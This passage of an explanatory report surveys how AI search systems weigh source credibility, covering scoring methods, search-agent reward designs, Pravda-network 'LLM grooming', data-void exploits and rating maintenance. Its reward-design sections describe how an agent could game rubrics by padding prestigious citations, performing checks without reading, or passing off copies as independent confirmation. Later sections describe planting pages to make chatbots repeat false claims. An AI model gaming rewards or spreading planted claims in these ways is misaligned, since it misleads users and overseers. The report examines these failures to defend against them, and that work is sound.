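AB is the squared distance between A and B, and AC and BC are defined the same way. A document's credibility score is 1 divided by its estimated squared distance from the truth. Suppose AB is 2, while AC and BC are both 6. The estimates are then 1 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C, so A and B each score 1 and C scores 0.2.

The formula fails badly when one document copies another. If B is a copy of A, AB is 0 and the estimated distance from the truth is 0 for both documents, so their credibility becomes infinite even if the original was false. A developer would have to merge copies first, and rewritten copies would still cause problems.

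CrEst improved answers in many of the tests. On questions that require combining several facts, one version raised the accuracy of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters from 43% to 50% but lowered a Gemma model's from 27% to 23%. Some of the gains probably came from filtering out irrelevant documents, because a document on a different subject is usually less similar to the others than one with a single wrong fact.

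Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can favour unreliable documents when most of the documents are unreliable. They think this is rare in practice, but it is what happens in a data void.

ReliableRAG rates the credibility of individual statements instead of whole documents. It breaks each document into facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Larkfield's drug halves migraine days", and a language model rates each fact's credibility in advance. When answering a question, the system combines that rating with the fact's relevance and reasons from the highest-scoring facts. Jiang and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on three sets of questions with planted misinformation.

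Rating each fact separately is useful when an otherwise good page contains one false sentence, which a single reliability estimate for the whole source can't detect. But the rating depends on how plausible the fact looks to the model, so it is little help with a new trial result.

### What search agents earn rewards for

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and learns to repeat what scores well. Most of the systems below use GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Many search agents receive a reward only for a correct final answer, so they get the same reward for a lucky guess as for careful research.

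*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) introduces Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR). A model first splits a difficult question into simple statements with missing names. A statement counts if the agent's final response fills in the names, the pages cited in the response support the statement, and the statement connects to the final answer through other supported statements.

Suppose a question has five statements and an agent satisfies three, giving it a rubric score of 0.6. If the best attempt at that question scored 0.8, CaRR divides 0.6 by 0.8 to get 0.75. The agent's total reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925 if its answer is correct, and zero if it is wrong, however good its citations are.

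CaRR raised the larger of two models from 18.9% to 24.8% on BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers. Its reward formula covers support and completeness, but not whether a cited page is reliable. An agent still has an indirect incentive to avoid unreliable pages, since believing one can lead it to a wrong answer. That incentive is probably weak here because the training questions are difficult mainly due to obscured names, not misleading sources.

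*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards individual steps in an agent's research as well as the final report. For each point in a task's rubric, a model keeps a list of the support found so far. When the agent opens a page, it earns credit only for support that isn't already on the list, and the search that found the page shares that credit. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on four tests of research reports to 61.7, from 58.2 when only the final report earned a reward.

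This discourages an agent from collecting copies, but its credit formula doesn't include reliability either. If an advertisement is the first page to state a drug's benefit, it gets the credit. A good trial that later reports the same benefit may get little or none, even though the trial is the first real evidence. *STAMP* (2026) also gives credit to the step that first exposed a piece of evidence, but only if the evidence has been verified.

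The names of these methods can be misleading. In *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), "source-aware" training teaches a model to distinguish what it retrieved from what it remembers. This training greatly reduced fabricated evidence, but an agent can still accurately report claims from an unreliable page.

### Rewards that include reliability

At least two projects from 2026 reward some form of reliability. In *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026) train a small model to choose which specialised search service should handle a query. Part of its reward is another model's rating of the results, which combines relevance with a "Trust" score for the credibility of their sources. The trained model scored 0.77 on a standard measure of ranking, compared with 0.59 for Amazon's Nova Lite. That measure covers relevance, so it can't show whether the trust score led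 to better sources.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, reward answers for how they combine their sources. They first examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant. All had passed an accuracy check, but a third cited several pages that traced back to a single origin.

Their grader puts an answer through a series of checks and stops at the first failure.

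| Where the answer stops | Reward |
|---|---|
| Its main claim has no valid citation | 0 |
| Only one source supports the claim | 0.17 |
| Several sources support it, but they share an origin | 0.33 |
| It misses a conflict between sources | 0.50 |
| It misstates what the sources agree on, or doesn't say which ones disagree | 0.67 |
| It settles a conflict badly, such as by preferring weaker or older evidence | 0.83 |
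| It passes every check | 1 |

This comes close to rewarding a model for following the draft rubric's rule that copies count once. But authority matters only in the last check, and only if the sources conflict, so two gossip sites that separately reached the same false conclusion could earn full marks.

The reward also undervalues answers that need only one source. If a user asks what Larkfield announced, the press release is enough, but an answer that cites only the press release earns 0.17. When every available page has the same origin, an honest answer can't earn more than 0.33. If the grader failed to notice, a model could then earn a higher reward by presenting copies as independent confirmation.

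Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to do this grading, then used it to train another model to write answers. On 512 questions, a separate judge's average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale of 1 to 7. Much of the improvement came from learning to cite sources at all, as the number of answers without a valid citation fell from 186 to 20. Among answers with a valid citation, the average rose only from 3.88 to 4.32.

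The number of answers that passed every check doubled, but only from 25 to 50. The search results were fixed during this training, so the model learned to use the pages it was given better but didn't learn to find more reliable ones. The researchers also point out that the reward measures how well an answer uses its evidence and doesn't replace checking whether the answer is true.

### Combining support with reliability

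Suppose a developer gives each answer a support score and a source rating, both from 0 to 1. Answer A cites a modest local website that fully supports it, while Answer B cites a famous outlet that doesn't support it at all. The developer cares most about reliability, so the source rating makes up 70% of the reward and the support score 30%.

| | Support | Rating | Weighted average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
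| Answer A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Answer B | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |

The weighted average makes B the better answer, so training would teach the model to cite famous sources for claims they don't support. In this example, A scores higher only if support has a weight above 0.375. Support needs more than half the weight to guarantee that a fully supported answer beats an unsupported one, whatever their ratings.

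Multiplying the scores prevents a high rating from making up for a complete lack of support, but a high rating can still make up for partial support. An answer half supported by the famous outlet would earn 0.5 and still beat A. It is safer to count the rating only when the support is adequate. The developer must also give some reward for admitting that no good source exists, or the model will learn to give any citation rather than none.

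The rating is easy to game if it depends on the website's name. Several existing tests grade sources this way, and a developer might turn them into rewards. *DREAM* (2026) describes one that gives government agencies and leading universities 9 or 10 out of 10, and social media 1 to 3. The test then averages the scores of all the sites a report cites. A report that depends on one social media post with a score of 2 could raise its average to 8.4 by citing four government sites, each with a score of 10, for trivial facts.

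*JADE* (2026) gives a report's first source full weight, its second half weight, its third one-third weight, and so on. A report that cites one source with a score of 1 and two with a score of 0.2 would get 0.64 overall if the best source comes first and 0.35 if it comes last, although the evidence is the same. Jin and colleagues tell their grader to give every .gov and .edu site full marks for authority, so an agent could earn full marks by citing a student's personal page on a university website.

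These shortcuts are reasonable for comparing systems that weren't trained on the test, but they are more dangerous as rewards, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

### Rewarding the check instead of the source

A developer could instead reward the steps a fact-checker takes, such as looking up an unfamiliar publisher or tracing a claim to its origin. An agent could then earn the reward for investigating a small, unlisted site and finding it trustworthy, and the developer wouldn't need a rating for every publisher.

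An agent rewarded for the steps of checking a source can perform them without actually evaluating the source. If each search earns a point, it will run far more searches than the question needs. Rewarding a model for explaining why a source is trustworthy has a similar weakness, since the model can choose the source first and then write a convincing reason.

| What earns the reward | How an agent could earn it without the benefit | What would make that harder |
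|---|---|---|
| Citing highly rated sites | Add prestigious citations for minor facts | Score only the sources that the main claims depend on |
| Citing pages that support the answer | Choose whatever claim is easiest to support | Check that the answer covers what the user asked |
| Looking up publishers | Search and ignore the results | Change what the search reveals and see whether the answer responds |
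| Tracing claims to their origin | Open the original without reading it | Plant a difference between the original and the reports |

The last two remedies use pairs of tasks, as several of the draft rubric's tests do. For example, an agent's search might reveal in one task that a drug's maker paid for the only study of the drug, and in the other that a public body did. The agent would earn the full reward only if it were more cautious in the first task.

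Su and colleagues tried a form of paired training on their label problem. They showed the model each claim twice, once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of verdicts that changed in the main setting fell from 8.9% to 7.8%, without a loss of accuracy. Rewarding the model directly for responding appropriately to trust labels did not clearly reduce that share. Paired training had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model. The training was short and used only 311 original claims, so a longer run might do more.

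The most direct alternative is to reward accurate beliefs and let the model learn which sources help. A developer could choose claims known to be true or false, supply a mix of good, bad and copied pages, and ask for the probability p that each claim is true. The reward could be 1 − (1 − p)² if the claim is true and 1 − p² if it is false. A model that became 90% sure of a false claim after reading three copies of the same page would receive 0.19, while one that stayed at 40% would receive 0.84. Under this rule, a model gets the highest average reward by reporting the probability it believes.

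That reward doesn't include a source rating, so the model would have no reason to cite a famous outlet for show. It could still succeed by remembering the answers, so the questions should concern invented facts or events after its training. Reputable sources should sometimes be wrong in the training pages, or the model will learn to defer to them every time. But planted errors shouldn't be far more common than errors on the real web, because the model would then learn to distrust good sources.

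## How a source standard fails in use

In the training and tests described so far, a developer or researcher usually chose the questions, the pages or both. Once a system is in use, other people decide what it finds, and some of them want it to be wrong. A standard can also fail without an attacker, such as when an outlet changes hands or no reliable source has covered the subject.

### Planted pages and the Pravda network

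Someone without access to an AI model can try to make it repeat a false claim by publishing the claim where the system will find it when it searches, or where developers will collect it as training text. Researchers call such attempts "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Data voids make this easier because no other pages on the subject compete with the planted one.

The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The network's operators may have been publishing for machines, since it had so few human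 readers.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a rate of 5% in their own test in April 2025, reported in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They argued that chatbots cite the network's sites mainly when they can find nothing better, not because Russia has successfully manipulated the chatbots.

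| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims from the network | 13 questions: 5 from NewsGuard's report, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 mostly on obscure claims from Pravda sites |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious versions of each | Plain yes-or-no questions |
| Answers | 450 | 416, from four copies of each chatbot in each of two countries |
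| What counted as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 34% | 5% |
| Answers linking to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

Much of the gap probably comes from how the prompts were worded and how the answers were scored. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to make a chatbot produce misinformation, which tests its safeguards more than its choice of sources. About 151 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 linked to a Pravda site, so at least 95 repeated a claim without linking to the network. Those chatbots may have found the claim elsewhere, since Pravda sites copy their material from other publishers.

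Alyukov and colleagues have better evidence about when the citations appear. All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site were replies to NewsGuard's questions or the obscure ones, and only four used the site to support a false claim. But the researchers asked only 13 questions, and one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot, gave 28 of the 34 answers. The pattern also doesn't rule out manipulation, because deliberately filling a data void would produce it too. The researchers reply that Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media cover them, so they don't seem to target gaps. Neither study compared the same chatbot with web search on and off, the most direct way to separate poisoned training from poor search results.

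A later experiment showed that deliberate planting can work. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, invented 56 narratives on subjects with little coverage, published one page about each, and asked three chatbots about them. The planted page turned up in 31% of the answers. Only about a quarter of the answers that used its content warned the user about it, and asking in a sceptical tone made no reliable difference. So data voids and manipulation can both explain the same failure.

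The largest later study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), proposes a third cause, the way AI assistants retrieve pages in Russian. It covers 18,263 answers collected from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to these sources, far less than openly Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented subjects, so data voids can't explain most of them either. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely told users that a source was state-affiliated.

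Other recent tests produced very different results on how often chatbots fail. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions about recent false narratives and reported that the chatbots did surprisingly well. A study by the think tank Demos, which InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes, found that about one in six answers supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested claims in about 70% of answers. That test used subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and its figure includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. The choice of questions affects these results at least as much as the quality of the chatbots does.

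The clearest sign of planted content is a surprising claim whose sources all trace back to one publisher or group of publishers. Developers can track how many answers depend on a single origin and look for sudden increases on one subject.

Blocking known propaganda sites still leaves many pages that support the same narratives. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) had trained coders check 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of common pro-Kremlin narratives. A blocklist caught only 35% of the supporting pages, and 69% of those it missed were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* about sanctions rebounding on Europe. A newspaper can reasonably publish that opinion, so some of these misses were not errors. The best language model, which classified pages by their text instead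 of their addresses, had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the blocklist.

GDI's own test of a 191-site blocklist on Claude nearly eliminated those sites from the search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the false claims barely changed. With 34 answers in each condition, the test could have missed a real effect. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reports a better result. Leading chatbots repeated false claims in 20% of answers, while a system using NewsGuard's site ratings and its catalogue of debunked claims repeated none. But NewsGuard sells both products, the test had only 30 prompts, and a catalogue can't help with a claim that nobody has debunked yet.

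Attribution, which the draft rubric already requires, is a better remedy. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that it had found no independent verification. Mistral once stated as fact that Russia had taken it. Warnings like Claude's would also apply to many honest pages that are the only source on their subject. If one in 50 such pages were planted, 49 of every 50 warnings would be about honest pages, and users might learn to ignore the warnings.

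### Errors that return as confirmation

Circular sourcing begins when a writer copies a claim from a reference work or an AI system without crediting it. The copy looks like an independent source, and people can then cite it as evidence for the original.

Circular sourcing predates chatbots. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as evidence for the name.

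AI-generated text makes such loops faster and harder to spot. A journalist may draft an article with a chatbot, which can later find the article in a search and cite it. Grokipedia sometimes cited conversations with Grok, without an article in between. Propaganda can enter the loop too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors repeatedly cited Pravda sites, and that material from those sites also appeared in chatbots' answers. This doesn't prove that the chatbots got the material from Wikipedia, but a system that accepts Wikipedia as a source and blocks Pravda sites could still pick up their claims through Wikipedia.

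One sign of circular sourcing is that later reports add no new witness, document or measurement to the first. A developer, unlike outsiders, can also check whether its own system stated the claim before any of the pages the system now cites existed. If it did, those pages may have copied the system.

The best remedy is to require important claims to trace back to evidence outside the loop, such as a court record or a named witness. Tracing a claim takes up to three extra searches, by the earlier estimate for lateral reading, and some true claims will fail this test because their original source is offline. Comparing new pages with the system's past answers also requires storing those answers, which may contain private information.

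### Ratings that outlive the outlet

A rating describes an outlet as it was when someone checked it, but lists usually attach the rating to a web address, which can change owners, as CNET's did. A more extreme case is The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a popular technology site that closed in 2015. In 2024 a new owner revived it and published AI-generated articles under the names of writers who had left years earlier. A system using a good rating from 2014 would have treated those articles as reliable, and checking the authors' names would have made them seem more so.

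Warning signs include a new owner, a sudden jump in the number of articles, unfamiliar subjects, and authors who say they no longer work there. Software can watch for the first three.

Every rating should have an expiry date, and a change of owner should trigger an immediate review. Suppose a list covers 10,000 outlets and each review takes two hours. Reviewing every outlet annually would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time staff. Reviewing the 1,000 most-cited outlets annually and the rest every four years would take 6,500 hours a year, or about four staff. But a rarely cited outlet could then have a misleading rating for nearly four years if the software missed a change of owner. When a rating expires, the system should treat the outlet as unrated, not as unreliable.

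### When trusted outlets are wrong together

Reputable outlets can make the same mistake because they depend on the same officials, news agency or data. In March 1933 Gareth Jones, a Welsh freelance journalist, walked through villages in Soviet Ukraine and correctly reported that people there were starving. The famine killed millions, but Walter Duranty of *The New York Times*, who had won a Pulitzer Prize the year before, denied Jones's report, and other Moscow correspondents also disputed it.

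The correspondents worked for different employers, but they all needed Soviet officials' permission to stay in the country and send their stories. Eugene Lyons, the United Press correspondent in Moscow, later admitted that he and his colleagues had discredited Jones to keep the censors' goodwill. A source standard based on reputation would have ranked Duranty well above Jones, and counting the correspondents as independent witnesses would have made the error worse.

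A source standard may be failing when several trusted outlets depend on the same thing and haven't answered first-hand evidence from a source that contradicts them. The remedy is to let such evidence outweigh the ratings, at least when a mistake would matter a lot, though this will let some false claims through.

Suppose a low-rated source contradicts the trusted outlets in 1,000 cases and is right in 20 of them. A careful check that accepts 80% of the source's correct claims and 2% of its false ones would accept 16 correct claims and about 20 false ones. The system shouldn't side with the source just because a claim passes this check. It should tell the user that the claim is disputed, describe the evidence, and look for a record that could settle the matter.

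### Languages and subjects with few sources

A standard built around national English-language news is little help to someone who asks in Armenian or about a county office. For *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (September 2026), Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. Fake videos of rock stars doing so had spread months earlier, and fact-checkers had debunked them. The chatbots still answered "yes" in 11 of 24 replies. Claude named a musician, but the journalists found no such criticism by that person, though that doesn't prove there was none.

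Answers in smaller languages don't always cite hostile-state sources more often. In the Latvian study, answers in Latvian cited them far less often than answers in Russian, a much larger language in which the Russian state publishes heavily. *Talking Points*, an earlier study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, found that the language of the question made less difference. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for German and French. A developer therefore has to test each language instead of guessing from its size.

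Local subjects cause a different problem, because a good outlet may describe the wrong place or year. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that American election procedures vary by state and often by county, and can change between elections. A highly rated national newspaper may have an accurate article on postal voting that doesn't apply in the user's county. The county election office is the better source, even if no rating service has assessed it.

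Gaps in source ratings for particular languages and subjects don't show up in an overall average. A developer should report, for each language and subject, how often the system found no rated source and how often it declined to answer. Getting different answers to the same factual question in different languages is another sign of these gaps.

The best remedy is to pay local editors, librarians and specialists to identify good sources, including official ones, and keep the list up to date. The Icelandic archive, which experts had stopped updating, lacked answers to about half of the questions. For a small language, this work is expensive per user. Searching in a larger language and translating the results is cheaper, but it replaces local reporting with an outsider's view.

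### Who sets the standard

If a newspaper trusts a bad source, its rivals may expose the mistake, but when one company's standard determines what an AI system cites, a mistake reaches everyone who uses the system. Few of them will ever see the pages it left out. The company may also have a conflict of interest, since it might be paying some publishers for content and fighting others in court.

With a central standard, specialists can respond quickly to a new deception campaign and apply the same rule to everyone, which individual users can't do. A developer can also borrow a standard from a public authority. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, filtered domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, out of its training data. The main objection is that whoever controls the standard, or can pressure its owner, influences every answer. A sanctions list also records a political and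 legal decision about an outlet, not how often the outlet is wrong.

**Public ratings with a right of appeal.** If ratings and the reasons for them are public, outsiders can find mistakes and publishers can contest them. Even a failed appeal can be useful. RT France challenged the EU's broadcasting ban in court and lost in 2022, but the judges had to explain their decision. The main objection is that deceptive publishers can study the criteria and fake what earns a good rating. They may also have more time and money for appeals than a small local newspaper. Openness doesn't guarantee trust either. Wikipedia has been accused of bias, and rating services have been disputed.

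People disagree about which outlets deserve trust, so users should be able to ask for only peer-reviewed research, or for no state media. The main objection is that people may exclude the sources most likely to correct them. Many users will also never change the settings, so the company's default will still determine what they see.

A company could combine these approaches by keeping its compulsory blocklist short and reserving it for documented deception, such as sites that impersonate real newspapers. It could publish its other ratings, accept appeals against them, and let users set stricter or looser limits. When a user's limits exclude evidence that would have changed the answer, the system should tell the user.

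### A maintenance routine

A developer needs good records to investigate any of these failures. The log for each answer should include the ratings the system used, their dates, and the versions of the model and the list, along with the searches and pages already suggested for lateral reading. Recording only the links in the answer isn't enough. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes searched in a way that produced no citations, so GDI's researchers had to infer its sources from the text.

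Tests need enough questions to distinguish a real change from chance. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a figure of 20% for July, so nearly all of the rise came in the last month. The chatbots may have become worse, or the August claims may have been harder.

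NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) describes a test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims. If the share of chatbots that repeat a claim typically varies by 20 percentage points from one claim to the next, a test with ten claims has a margin of error of about 12 points, however many chatbots it includes. Using 100 claims would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

The developer should also ask each question several times. Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye ranged from no evidence that Russia controlled the village to a statement of fact that it did. In the tests by Alyukov and colleagues, two copies of Gemini gave different verdicts on the same question 17% of the time.

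The intervals below are a reasonable starting point, not a research finding.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every answer | Save the log, with private details removed |
| Every week | Have a person review a sample of answers that depend on one origin or an unrated publisher |
| Whenever the model, search tool, instructions or list changes | Repeat a fixed set of at least 100 questions and review every answer that changed |
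| Every three months | Add new questions about recent events, data voids and each supported language |
| Every year | Renew the ratings of the most-cited outlets, and check a sample of their claims with the outlets' names hidden |

The fixed questions make results comparable over time, and the new ones reveal problems that the fixed ones can't. Both sets should include some questions with no good answer, to test whether the system declines to answer them.

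Publishers, users, outside researchers and anyone an answer describes should be able to appeal against a source's rating. An appeal should identify a specific claim, subject or change of ownership, to discourage general complaints about bias. Someone who didn't set the original rating should decide the appeal within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, and publish the reasons. If several appeals succeed in the same language or subject, the developer should review all the ratings there, because smaller publishers may have the same problem and not know they can appeal.
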